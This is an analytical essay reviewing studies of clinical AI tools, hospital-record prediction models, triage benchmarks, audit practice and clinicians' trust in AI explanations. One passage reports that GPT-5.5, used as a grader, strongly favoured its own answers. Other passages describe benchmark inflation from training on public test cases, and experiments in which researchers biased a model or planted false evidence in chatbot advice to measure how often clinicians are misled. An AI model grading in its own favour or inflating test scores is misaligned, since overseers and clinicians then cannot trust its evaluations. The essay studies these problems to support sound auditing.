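Palmer reports that three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. They had a preprint less than two weeks later. The preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in a single week.

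The 149 physicians who judged the answers each got questions from their own specialty. They saw two unlabelled answers side by side and recorded which was better, and by how much, on five dimensions. Feng and colleagues summarized the 1,156 comparisons as a win difference:

Win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%, where 0 means a system won as often as it lost. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the comparisons, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. It also led on clinical utility, completeness, source quality and how easy the answer was to verify. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 9.6% when only "much better" counted as a win.

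OpenEvidence helped plan and pay for the study, supplied the questions and ran the survey. None of the researchers has a tie to the company, and Feng analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Unlike the NYU researchers, they also published the questions, answers and ratings. Still, only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it more, with a win difference for accuracy of 33.8% against 22.6% among the others. Familiarity therefore explains some, but not most, of its lead.

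Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor results. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. When GPT-5.5 gave the longer answer, its win difference for accuracy rose to +2.1%. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2% when its answers were shorter.

The ratings of source quality are less informative than they look. In the main analysis, the physicians saw only the text of each answer, without the list of citations, yet they gave OpenEvidence its biggest lead, 38.8%, for source quality. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is enough time to read two answers and form an impression but hardly enough to open and check the references. Agreement on which answer was easier to verify was close to chance, at 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

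A second group of physicians saw the citations as well as the answers. OpenEvidence's lead for source quality rose to 59.3%, and its lead for accuracy rose from 24.7% to 35.7%. The citations may have helped the physicians notice errors in the other systems' answers. They may also have revealed which system wrote each answer, as the researchers warn, or made the same text look more accurate.

The HealthBench results are the most puzzling. Physicians also compared answers to 187 of its questions, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1%, but in the NYU study it had trailed GPT-5.2 on HealthBench by 25 percentage points. The studies used different samples and model versions. They also used different grading methods. The NYU study used a checklist, while the physicians chose between answers side by side, and a system can satisfy more checklist items but still lose when a specialist compares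 whole answers.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ordered the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three models' pooled judgments had practically no correlation with the physicians' rankings (−0.067). This supports the reviewer's doubts about using such a panel for HealthBench, and the same doubts apply to any audit in which language models grade each other.

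### Harm and omission in NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked what would happen to a patient if a doctor simply followed a system's plan. They used 100 de-identified written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, and made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

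For every case, three board-certified physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or higher meant the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Software matched each system's written plan to the list, and the software agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

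In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a serious reaction to the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

In the July 2026 version of the study, the four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases and the general models in 8.9% to 24.6%, according to Palmer. The tools were from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, and the differences among them weren't statistically significant. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions such as a missing urgent test are hard to catch because, unlike a wrong dose, they give the doctor nothing to look up.

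These percentages are not rates of injury. The grader often counts an action as missing if a plan implies it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

Instructions account for part of the difference. When the researchers asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already have carefully written instructions. Under every set of instructions, the four clinical tools as a group still did better than the four best general models. They also lost less accuracy when irrelevant details of a case changed.

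The choice of tools may have favored the clinical tools. Companies decided whether to give the researchers programming access, and some agreed only after seeing sample cases and the grading method. UpToDate Expert AI, the weaker of the two clinical tools in the NYU study, was not included. The cases also came from outpatient clinics and were mostly not urgent, so the results are weak evidence about cases like the breathless woman's. The nearest comparison for emergencies is indirect. Jia and colleagues compared OpenEvidence's triage results with an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

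Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations either, so nobody in the three comparisons checked whether the sources supported the sentences citing them. Yet citations are the main reason to expect a tool with a curated library to be more trustworthy.

### Which questions go to which tool

General models did better on NYU's queries to GPT, and OpenEvidence did better on queries to OpenEvidence, so each comparison favoured the kind of system its questions came from. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions and that those in Feng's study were far longer. However, the 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print as a random sample are nearly all a single sentence, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, or whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy.

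Adam Rodman uses OpenEvidence rather than a general model for lookups, and told Spichak that he regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works. If many doctors divide their questions this way, a hospital can't learn much from knowing which tool performs best overall. It would do better to sample its own doctors' questions, sort them into lookups and patient-specific problems, and compare the tools on each kind.

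NOHARM included a randomized trial that offers some evidence of which tools doctors choose. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with no AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. OpenEvidence announced that physicians used its tool in 22.3% of responses in the free-choice condition, compared with 19.8% for all other outside AI tools combined. That condition had 202 responses, so the percentages correspond to 45 and 40 responses.

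Physicians scored higher with AI available than without it, but lower than the best models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have outscored GPT-5.4, so their plans included something useful that the model had missed.

### Newer models

Newer models have appeared on both sides since the summer. OpenEvidence now offers a model called Darwin to selected institutions as a research preview. TechTarget reports that in the company's own tests, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 missed two (99.7%), Gemini 3.7 Flash missed five (99.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol missed six (99.1%). These differences are too small for MedQA to separate the leading systems, regardless of contamination. OpenEvidence reported these results although it had attacked the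 NYU study for using the same test.

Darwin also came first on NOHARM and two other benchmarks in those tests. Because 30% of NOHARM's cases are now public, Wu and colleagues checked how easily training on them could inflate a model's score. After they trained MedGemma 1.5 on the public cases, its score was almost perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they had tested showed this pattern. Claims about newer models need the same check, and buyers should ask for scores on the private cases.

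### What this says about small curated models

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the two products that lost in the *Nature Medicine* study are small models, and either could be built on a large general model. Some readers still took the study as a judgment on small models. Dennstädt's report *Medicine*, for the German news site heise, described the losing systems as "specialized small models".

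Each comparison therefore tested a whole product, including its search engine, library, instructions, language model and page layout. OpenEvidence could have lost at NYU because of a weak model, a poor search or a cluttered browser page, and the clinical tools could have won in NOHARM because of their libraries or well-written instructions. The results can help a hospital choose between products, but they neither support nor refute the case for small models trained on expert-chosen material. Small models fine-tuned for medicine and models that predict outcomes from hospital records need separate evidence.

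*Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) comes closer to testing the value of a curated library. It compared a long COVID chatbot, which relies on expert consensus supplemented by newer research, with OpenEvidence on 50 questions that six experts selected. The chatbot averaged 4.31 out of 5 and OpenEvidence 4.27. Three of OpenEvidence's answers received the lowest possible mark on at least one dimension, and none of the chatbot's did. A library on one disease can apparently do about as well as a much broader one on questions about that disease. But GPT-4o was the only judge, and the two products may differ in much besides their libraries.

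A better experiment would change one part at a time. Researchers could give the same library, search engine and instructions to an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and to a large general model, then have clinicians check whether every citation supports its sentence. If the small model did as well, a hospital could run it on its own machines and inspect each step between the question and the answer. Researchers could then keep the model the same and replace the curated library with an ordinary web search to measure what the experts' selection adds.

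## Small models that predict from hospital records

A small model trained on one hospital's records has a better chance of beating a large general model at prediction than at answering medical questions. A model can learn from published text whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy, and the answer is much the same in New York and Boston. But the breathless woman's chance of being back in hospital within 30 days of going home depends on things no textbook covers, such as how early her hospital discharges people, how soon a clinic can see her, and whether anyone at home will notice if she gets worse.

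Medical training can even make a small model worse at answering questions. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that small general models beat small medical ones. Llama-3-8B got 59.7% of licensing-style questions right, and a medical version of it got 57.2%. The study was aimed at emergency departments, but none of its tests used hospital records.

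Prediction also spares developers much of the work of labelling, because hospital records already contain the outcomes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* uses earlier notes to create each question and later notes to answer it, so nobody has to label the outcomes by hand. These labels are imperfect. A patient who is readmitted in a different health system may be counted as not readmitted, and outcomes include the effects of treatment, which is why asthma appeared protective in the pneumonia data.

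### Lang1 and its five tasks

The Lang1 models have 100 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues tested them on five tasks drawn from 668,331 notes. The models had to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days of discharge (about 11% did), whether the patient would die during the stay (just under 2% did), how long the stay would last, how the patient would score on a standard index of chronic illness, and whether the insurer would at first refuse to pay. The test notes came from 2024, later than all the training data.

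Each task was a multiple-choice question. For a yes-or-no question, the model gives "no" a raw score a and "yes" a raw score b, which convert to a probability:

P(yes) = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a is 2 and b is 0, the probability of "yes" is about 12%. The table shows average AUROCs over the five tasks. "Untuned" models were not trained on the tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training on the tasks | Mean AUROC | Range |
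|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | All parameters | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Small added set | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Untuned | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | All parameters | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Untuned | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

DeepSeek R1 was the best untuned model, but it did well only at predicting death, where it scored 0.942. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports describe the signs of approaching death well. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek R1 did worst at predicting insurance refusals, which depend on how local insurers behave.

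Untuned Lang1 did no better, even after pre-training on millions of hospital notes. Its reading comprehension improved during pre-training, but its predictions of what would happen to patients stayed near or below chance until the researchers also trained it on examples with known outcomes.

GPT-4o's AUROC is probably too low. The researchers couldn't see the model's raw scores, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If the model's underlying risk estimate for a patient is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that all ten answers will be "no". At 15%, the chance is about 20%. Two such patients who both got ten "no" answers would both score zero, and the AUROC would not reflect the difference in their estimated risk.

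The Llama 3.2 figure also seems to understate the model's ability, because it appears to come from one Llama trained on all five tasks together, while the Lang1 figure comes from models trained on one task each. In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report scores for Llama models trained on one task each, which average about 0.826. In the revised version, they report that joint training lowered Llama's score by 10.4 points, almost exactly the difference between the two Llama figures. When both are trained on one task at a time, Lang1's lead over a general model of its own size is about 0.03, not 0.13.

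The same correction puts the little Llama ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's method of training may have held it back. To fit it into memory, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters alone and adds a correction to some of its matrices:

New matrix = W + (α/r) × B × A

W is the original matrix, α is a fixed scaling factor, and A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536 when r is 8, as it was here. Lang1-1B beat a model 70 times its size, but the researchers adjusted every parameter in the small model and only a tiny added set in the large one.

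Even the best of these predictions misses many patients who will be readmitted. Suppose Lang1's readmission scores have an AUROC of 0.767 and follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who return and one for those who don't. Of 1,000 discharged patients, about 113 will return. If the hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of the others, it will flag about 45 of the 113, along with 89 patients who won't return.

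### What the hospital notes added

Lang1's training corpus contained 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text, so about 11% of it was clinical. But the developers sampled the two sources equally, so clinical notes made up about half of the text the models were trained on. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly two passes through the notes and about a quarter of the internet text.

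Pre-training on this mixture raised the readmission AUROC by about 0.05 over a model that started from random parameters and had the same labelled examples. It helped most when labels were scarce. With only 100 examples, Lang1-1B's AUROC was 0.179 higher than that of a Llama model with extra training on biomedical publications. This is a problem for the usual argument for curation, because a large volume of everyday hospital writing, filtered only to remove malformed and very short notes, helped more than the published literature.

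The corpus holds about 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients, and Jiang and colleagues say they can't make it public. They write that the model's internals "remain auditable", which is true for NYU Langone's own staff, but other researchers can't check whether, for example, one department's copied-and-pasted phrases are driving the predictions.

The researchers cut every note to its first 512 tokens during fine-tuning. Discharge notes average about 1,000 words, so fine-tuning typically used less than the first half of each note. Untuned models did no better with the full notes, but a model fine-tuned on them might learn to use a discharge plan that appears near the end.

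Training Lang1-1B cost about $180,000 at cloud prices, which a large health system can afford and a small rural hospital probably can't. The 7-billion-parameter version performed only slightly better, so a hospital would gain little here by paying for a bigger model.

### Large models on other hospitals' data

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *ReMedi* (2026) describes untuned models as close to guessing on mortality, readmission and length of stay. When asked directly who would die, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted death for 99.6% of the patients who died and 99.2% of those who survived. These predictions are useless as an alarm, but the problem may lie partly in the model's threshold for predicting death. When it reasoned before answering, its accuracy on mortality rose from 49.3% to 68.0%.

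*GLoC-EHR* (2026) also found that untuned language models performed far worse than every trained model on records written out as text. The trained models included gradient-boosted trees, a much older method that combines many small decision trees. These worked from counts of events in the record. Asking the language models to reason step by step made them worse. Brown, Yan and colleagues likewise favour locally trained models in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025).

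The main counter-evidence is *ClinicRealm* (2024), since updated with newer models. On free-text notes, untuned models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older clinical language models that had been fine-tuned for the task. On structured records, such as lists of test results, conventional models still did better when they had enough training data. These results fit the *GLoC-EHR* result but not the finding that Lang1 beat DeepSeek-R1 on notes. Lang1 is a newer design than the clinical models in *ClinicRealm* and had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for most tasks, which may explain the difference.

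Training on local outcomes can also help large models. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, gpt-oss-120b slightly outperformed GPT-5 after such training. Most of the general models in these studies are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so a hospital should test a current model before paying to build its own.

### An emergency-department benchmark

In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,083 cases from a Boston hospital. For each case, the model had to name three suitable specialties, list three likely diagnoses, and give the patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate lifesaving treatment) to 5 (needs nothing beyond an examination).

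The researchers tried each model untuned, with LoRA, with full fine-tuning, and with prefix tuning, which trains 20 artificial tokens placed before the input. They compared the results with two untuned commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Exact" means the triage level matched the nurse's. "Range" also accepts an answer one level too urgent, but level 1 patients must get level 1. For specialties and diagnoses, the table shows the average share of matches.

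| Task | Best untuned small model | Best adapted small model | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, exact | 53.6% | 66.0% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| Triage, range | 71.5% | 80.6% | 76.8% | 82.5% |
| Specialist referral | 68.2% | 75.2% | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis | 61.2% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 74.4% |

The small models gained most on triage, where it helps to know how one hospital's nurses use the scale. They still lagged on diagnosis, which relies more on general medical knowledge. The pattern makes sense, but the comparison has several problems.

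### Auditing the benchmark

The small models were trained on about 1,250 of the hospital's cases, while Claude was given none. This training could have taught them something as simple as which levels are common. Only 12 of the 2,083 patients were at level 4 and none was at level 5, so a model would improve by learning never to predict those levels, even if it learned nothing about medicine. A fairer test would give Claude some labelled examples in its prompt, or fine-tune a large open model on the same cases.

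A program that ignored the patient and always answered "level 2" would beat every model in the study on range accuracy. It would be scored as correct for every patient at level 2 and, under the range rule, every patient at level 3, who together make up 91% of the cases. But it would miss every patient who needed immediate lifesaving treatment. The published scores for untuned Qwen2.5-3B are 46.0% on range and 46.9% on exact matches. At least one of them must be wrong, because every exact match also counts as a range match.

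Any audit should report results for level 1 patients separately. The test set included 33 of these patients, whom nurses had judged to need immediate treatment. Sonnet put none of them at level 1, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model adapted with LoRA identified eight. This counts in favour of local training, but the Mistral model still missed the other 25.

The models' description of each patient's illness came from the discharge note, which a doctor wrote after the visit. A nurse meeting the breathless woman knows that she is short of breath, but her discharge note might also say that a scan found a clot. Hospitals normally write these notes for patients they admit, which probably explains why the benchmark has almost no patients at levels 4 and 5. It therefore barely tests whether a model would send someone with a sprained wrist to the front of the queue. The researchers also excluded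 patients marked as deceased, so the benchmark leaves out some of the sickest patients.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the referral labels by choosing specialties based on the final diagnoses. When Sonnet predicted those labels from the patient's history, it scored 71%. The small models were trained on Sonnet's labels for other patients, so their higher scores may partly reflect how Sonnet tends to label specialties. Doctors would have to review the labels to show whether the small models' referrals were any better.

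Triage labels record a nurse's decision, so a model trained on them learns to copy nurses, including their mistakes. A hospital could instead label each case by whether the patient went to intensive care within a day, though that outcome depends partly on how staff responded to the nurse's decision.

The lead on exact triage is only 3.3 percentage points, or about 14 of the roughly 418 test patients. With a test set of that size, a score near 66% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The published "±" figures cover only the variation between training runs. The winner was also the best of 24 combinations of model and training method, and choosing the top score this way tends to overstate its accuracy.

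### Moving a model to another hospital

Developers have known for years that notes differ between hospitals. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) used training notes from intensive care units in one Boston hospital and advised users to train the model on their own institution's records.

Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1-1B on records from Boston. The table gives AUROCs from the first version of their paper.

| Task | Trained and tested in New York | Trained in New York, tested in Boston | Fine-tuned and tested in Boston |
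|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Death in hospital | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Length of stay | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The Lang1 paper concludes that the model transfers well, because fine-tuning it on Boston records added very little. But the model scored lower in Boston than in New York, so a Boston hospital that bought it based on the New York scores would be disappointed. The Boston patients were all in intensive care, and their outcomes may be harder to predict.

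Performance can vary widely even within one health system. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a readmission model called ClinicLLM on notes from four hospitals in the same system and tested it on new patients from the following six months. Its AUROC was 0.746 at the first hospital, 0.730 at the second, 0.699 at the third and 0.512, barely better than chance, at the fourth. The first hospital supplied 102,275 training notes and the fourth only 3,451.

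The overall AUROC was 0.736, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not have suspected a problem. An ordinary test on randomly chosen notes from the training period would also have missed it, because the model scored 0.709 on those notes at the fourth hospital. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to test the model on later patients and check each hospital separately.

If the fourth hospital supplied the same share of later notes as of training notes, its figure rests on about 440 notes and 63 readmissions and has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way. But the fall from 0.709 is too large for chance alone to explain. Having fewer training notes doesn't fully explain it either, because the model did much better at the third hospital, which supplied only about 1,000 more.

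Fine-tuning on each hospital's own notes raised AUROC to 0.716 at the third hospital and 0.572 at the fourth. It also improved calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates. At the third hospital, the average gap between the two fell from 27 percentage points to 8. Using similar notes from the larger hospitals helped on the random test but not on later patients.

ClinicLLM also did worse for patients over 60 (0.648) than for young adults (0.808), and worse still for those with the most chronic illness (0.581). Part of the drop comes from the measure, which gives a model credit for ranking a frail 85-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old when all patients are scored together. Within the older group, that easy comparison disappears. Hospitals still have to decide which older patients need extra help, so the figure for that group is the relevant one.

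### What local operation gives an auditor

To keep using the exact version of a local model that it tested, a hospital should save the parameters, the software, the wording of the question and any LoRA matrices, and record a hash of each file as it would for training data. It also has to test the model in the form it will use, because hospitals often shrink models by storing each parameter with fewer digits (quantization), which can change answers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, tested open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for accuracy, calibration, the effect of quantization and whether differently worded versions of a question got the same answer.

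The hospital can also log each prediction, including the text the model received, the time, the model version, the raw scores and what the clinician saw. If the breathless woman collapses in the waiting room after getting a low score, an auditor can run her note again and should get the same score, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The auditor can then restore a missing oxygen reading or remove a misleading phrase and see how the score changes. With a closed service, the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

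These tests can be large because the records contain the outcomes. Lang1's readmission test used 97,586 notes from 2024. Rare outcomes require large tests. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* studies patients who go home from the emergency department and soon need admission. This happens after 1–2% of discharges, so an auditor would need 5,000 to 10,000 discharges to collect 100 cases. A hospital could rerun the whole test overnight whenever it retrained the model.

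A model that doesn't change can still perform worse as patients change. Lang1 scored lower on predicting readmission as the test notes got further from its training period, so its hospital has to keep monitoring it after deployment. Running the model locally helps only auditors to whom the hospital gives access. NYU Langone plans a secure service where trusted researchers can submit their own models to be tested on its notes. That would let outsiders compare models on the same patients, but not read Lang1's training data.

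### General models that call a predictor

A hospital can use both kinds of model together. A doctor could ask a general model about the breathless woman, and the model could send her note to a small local predictor, receive a risk of death of, say, 8%, and use that number in its answer. *GLoC-EHR* is a step toward this. It provides an interface between hospital records and a language model, whose reasoning cites events in the patient's record.

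Even if the predictor has passed its tests, the general model might not call it, might send yesterday's note, or might leave out the oxygen reading. It might also request the wrong prediction, since a low risk of dying during the hospital stay doesn't mean that the patient can safely wait two hours. Logs of every call would expose many of these mistakes, and ordinary software could check that the 8% in the answer matches the predictor's output.

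Checking whether the general model uses the number sensibly is harder. An auditor could keep the woman's note the same, replace the 8% with 1% and then with 60%, and see how the advice changes. If it never changes, the predictor is having no effect. If a score of 1% makes the general model discount her fast pulse and low oxygen, one bad prediction could send her to the waiting room. The hospital should also compare the combined system with the predictor alone and the general model alone on the same patients, because adding a good predictor doesn't guarantee better advice.

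If the general model runs outside the hospital, the hospital can protect privacy by sending it only the risk score and a few details instead of the full note, but the general model is then less likely to detect that the score doesn't fit the patient. The supplier may also update the general model at any time. The predictor's own test results would still hold after an update, but the hospital would have to repeat every test of how the two models work together.

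## How explanations change clinicians' trust

Clinicians' reliance on a model is well placed when they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. An explanation should help them tell the two apart, but it may instead make all the advice more convincing.

Suppose a model advises a doctor on 100 breathless patients, each of whom either needs urgent care or can wait. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With persuasive explanations, the doctor accepts 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With checkable explanations, which the doctor can test against the patient's notes, those figures are 80% and 20%. The last two columns show how many of the 100 decisions are correct if the model is right about 80 patients or about only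 30.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions, model right 80 times | Correct decisions, model right 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 68 | 63 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 60% | 80 | 55 |
| Checkable | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

With the better model, both kinds of explanation lead to 80 correct decisions, so a trial that measured only overall accuracy would find no difference between them. With the worse model, persuasion leads to eight fewer correct decisions. Raising acceptance of all advice by the same amount helps whenever the model is right more than half the time, provided that all mistakes are equally serious, which they often aren't. With the better model, the persuasive explanation changes 16 decisions from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If the 4 new errors are missed blood clots and the 16 corrected errors are unnecessary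 scans, patients may be better off if the doctor isn't persuaded.

A trial therefore has to include some wrong advice to test whether explanations can mislead clinicians. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that study was correct, so making it more persuasive could hardly do harm.

### A biased model that showed its bias

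In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians some bad advice. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from 13 US states, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be a cause.

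The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
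|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. They don't seem to have made clinicians easier to mislead, but they gave little protection.

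The losses from the biased model were much larger than the gains from the standard one. Without explanations, clinicians would need to use the standard model in at least about 80% of cases, and the biased one in the rest, to break even with using no AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations even exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This weakens the argument that doctors will catch a model's mistakes if they can see what it relies on. An auditor reviewing a hundred X-rays would probably have a better chance, because a bone highlighted repeatedly is harder to dismiss as a fluke than one highlighted once.

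Image explanations may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

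### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

A chatbot can support a wrong diagnosis with invented evidence. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to such errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong.

The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

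*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered advice suggested ALS, a usually fatal disease, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. The case file contained no such test, so a doctor could have caught the error by looking for the result.

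Physicians who had only unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The difference in how often the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the errors had no effect on scores in those cases, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

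The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no AI advice. Bihorac also points out that everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. It does show that flawed advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

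### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a model's advice. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

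| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Added heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Added similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Added text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as with the persuasive explanation in the 100-patient example. The text gave the best overall result because the model was usually right. By these figures, adding the text would have been worse than showing the prediction and confidence alone if the model had been right less than about 58% of the time.

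In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed their top three diagnoses for photographs of a much wider range of skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect. The researchers attribute this resistance to wrong advice to the doctors' expertise, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls a "firewall".

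That seems too strong, because the accuracy of doctors who start at 11.5% can't fall much. The clinicians in the JAMA trial of biased advice started at 73% and the mammogram readers at about 80%, and both groups became much less accurate. Better evidence for the value of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same skin task relied on the model more than the doctors did.

The researchers also found that doctors became more deferential if they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis. With text explanations, the share of "deferential" doctors rose by 19 points. But this label covers any doctor who was correct only on cases where the model was also correct. A doctor who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 75% chance of getting all of two or three wrong-advice cases wrong, and could easily count as deferential. Final accuracy was about the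 same whether doctors saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis.

Text explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text explanations and 0.08 without AI. This is promising because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or call a specialist, even if the first diagnosis is no better.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

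*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most favourable to written reasoning. 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

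Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them recognize the model's errors.

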